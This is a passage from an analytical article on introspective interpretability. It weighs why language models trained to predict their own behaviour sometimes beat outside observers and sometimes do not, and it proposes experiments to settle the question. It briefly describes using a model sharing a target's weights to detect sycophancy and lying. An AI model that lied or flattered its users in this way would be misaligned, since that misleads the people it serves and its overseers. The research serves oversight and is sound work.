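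By contrast, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), from the research lab Transluce, reported that an observer sharing Qwen3.6-27B's weights scored 0.907 on average at detecting behaviour such as sycophancy and lying, where 0.5 is chance. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may simply be fragile. They also suggest that varied conversations take more training data. A model could add information from its own inner workings only after learning the target's general tendencies. With hints, there is little to learn about those tendencies, so an advantage could appear early.

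Another explanation is the length of the answers. In the hint experiment, the target answers with a single letter, which the same model can work out again while predicting. A CHIVE behaviour can take hundreds of words to appear, but the predictor must answer "yes" or "no" at once, so it cannot first write out the response it would have given. If so, the two studies do not contradict each other, because Karvonen and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama on questions from conversations, not on hints.

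It is also possible that all the predictors had reached the limit of what can be predicted from the conversation alone. The four models in the Qwen and Llama comparison matched or nearly matched Opus, which could see only the text. In a separate experiment on Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus three tools that translate a model's activations into words or labelled features. Opus scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools' output often mentioned the edited detail and the behaviour but hardly ever connected the two. Either the connection is hard to find in the activations or current tools miss it.

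Changes to the model during training are a less likely reason for the missing advantage. Training a model to predict its own behaviour can change that behaviour, so that its predictions describe the model as it was before training. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, its predictions did not improve.

Shared weights may not account for the whole gap in the Transluce comparison. An outside model that read the transcripts without special training scored 0.828, well above the two outside models that had been trained for the task, so those two may have learned it badly.

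### An experiment that could settle the question

The dispute is partly about what counts as privileged access. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li requires that the other model have equal resources for training and prediction, and the same access to the target's inputs and outputs. Otherwise a model could outperform the other just by simulating itself. The hint experiment did not fully meet this condition, because Llama could not look up how Qwen answers a question without the hint.

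A better test would use one set of questions, one pair of models and equal amounts of training data, and vary whether the target answers with a single letter or writes a paragraph before choosing. If the models' advantage in explaining themselves appeared only with single-letter answers, self-simulation would be the likely cause. The researchers could check this by telling both explainers what the target answers without the hint and asking only whether it would follow the hint. Most of the advantage should then disappear for a target like Qwen, which follows nearly every hint.

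If the advantage survived with long answers, the variety of the CHIVE questions would be the more likely reason it did not appear there. Training on several times as many of those questions would then show whether the advantage appears with more data. Each comparison should also include an untrained model that reads the same text, to check that the outside explainer learned something from its training.

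Another test is to change the target's behaviour after explanation training has ended. A model that has only memorised facts about its old behaviour would go on describing that behaviour, whereas one that simulates itself should describe the new behaviour. According to *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, Guo and colleagues found in 2026 that trained self-explanations follow a model's current behaviour. This is evidence against pure memorisation, but it does not show that the model can tell why it gave an answer, because self-simulation would produce the same result.
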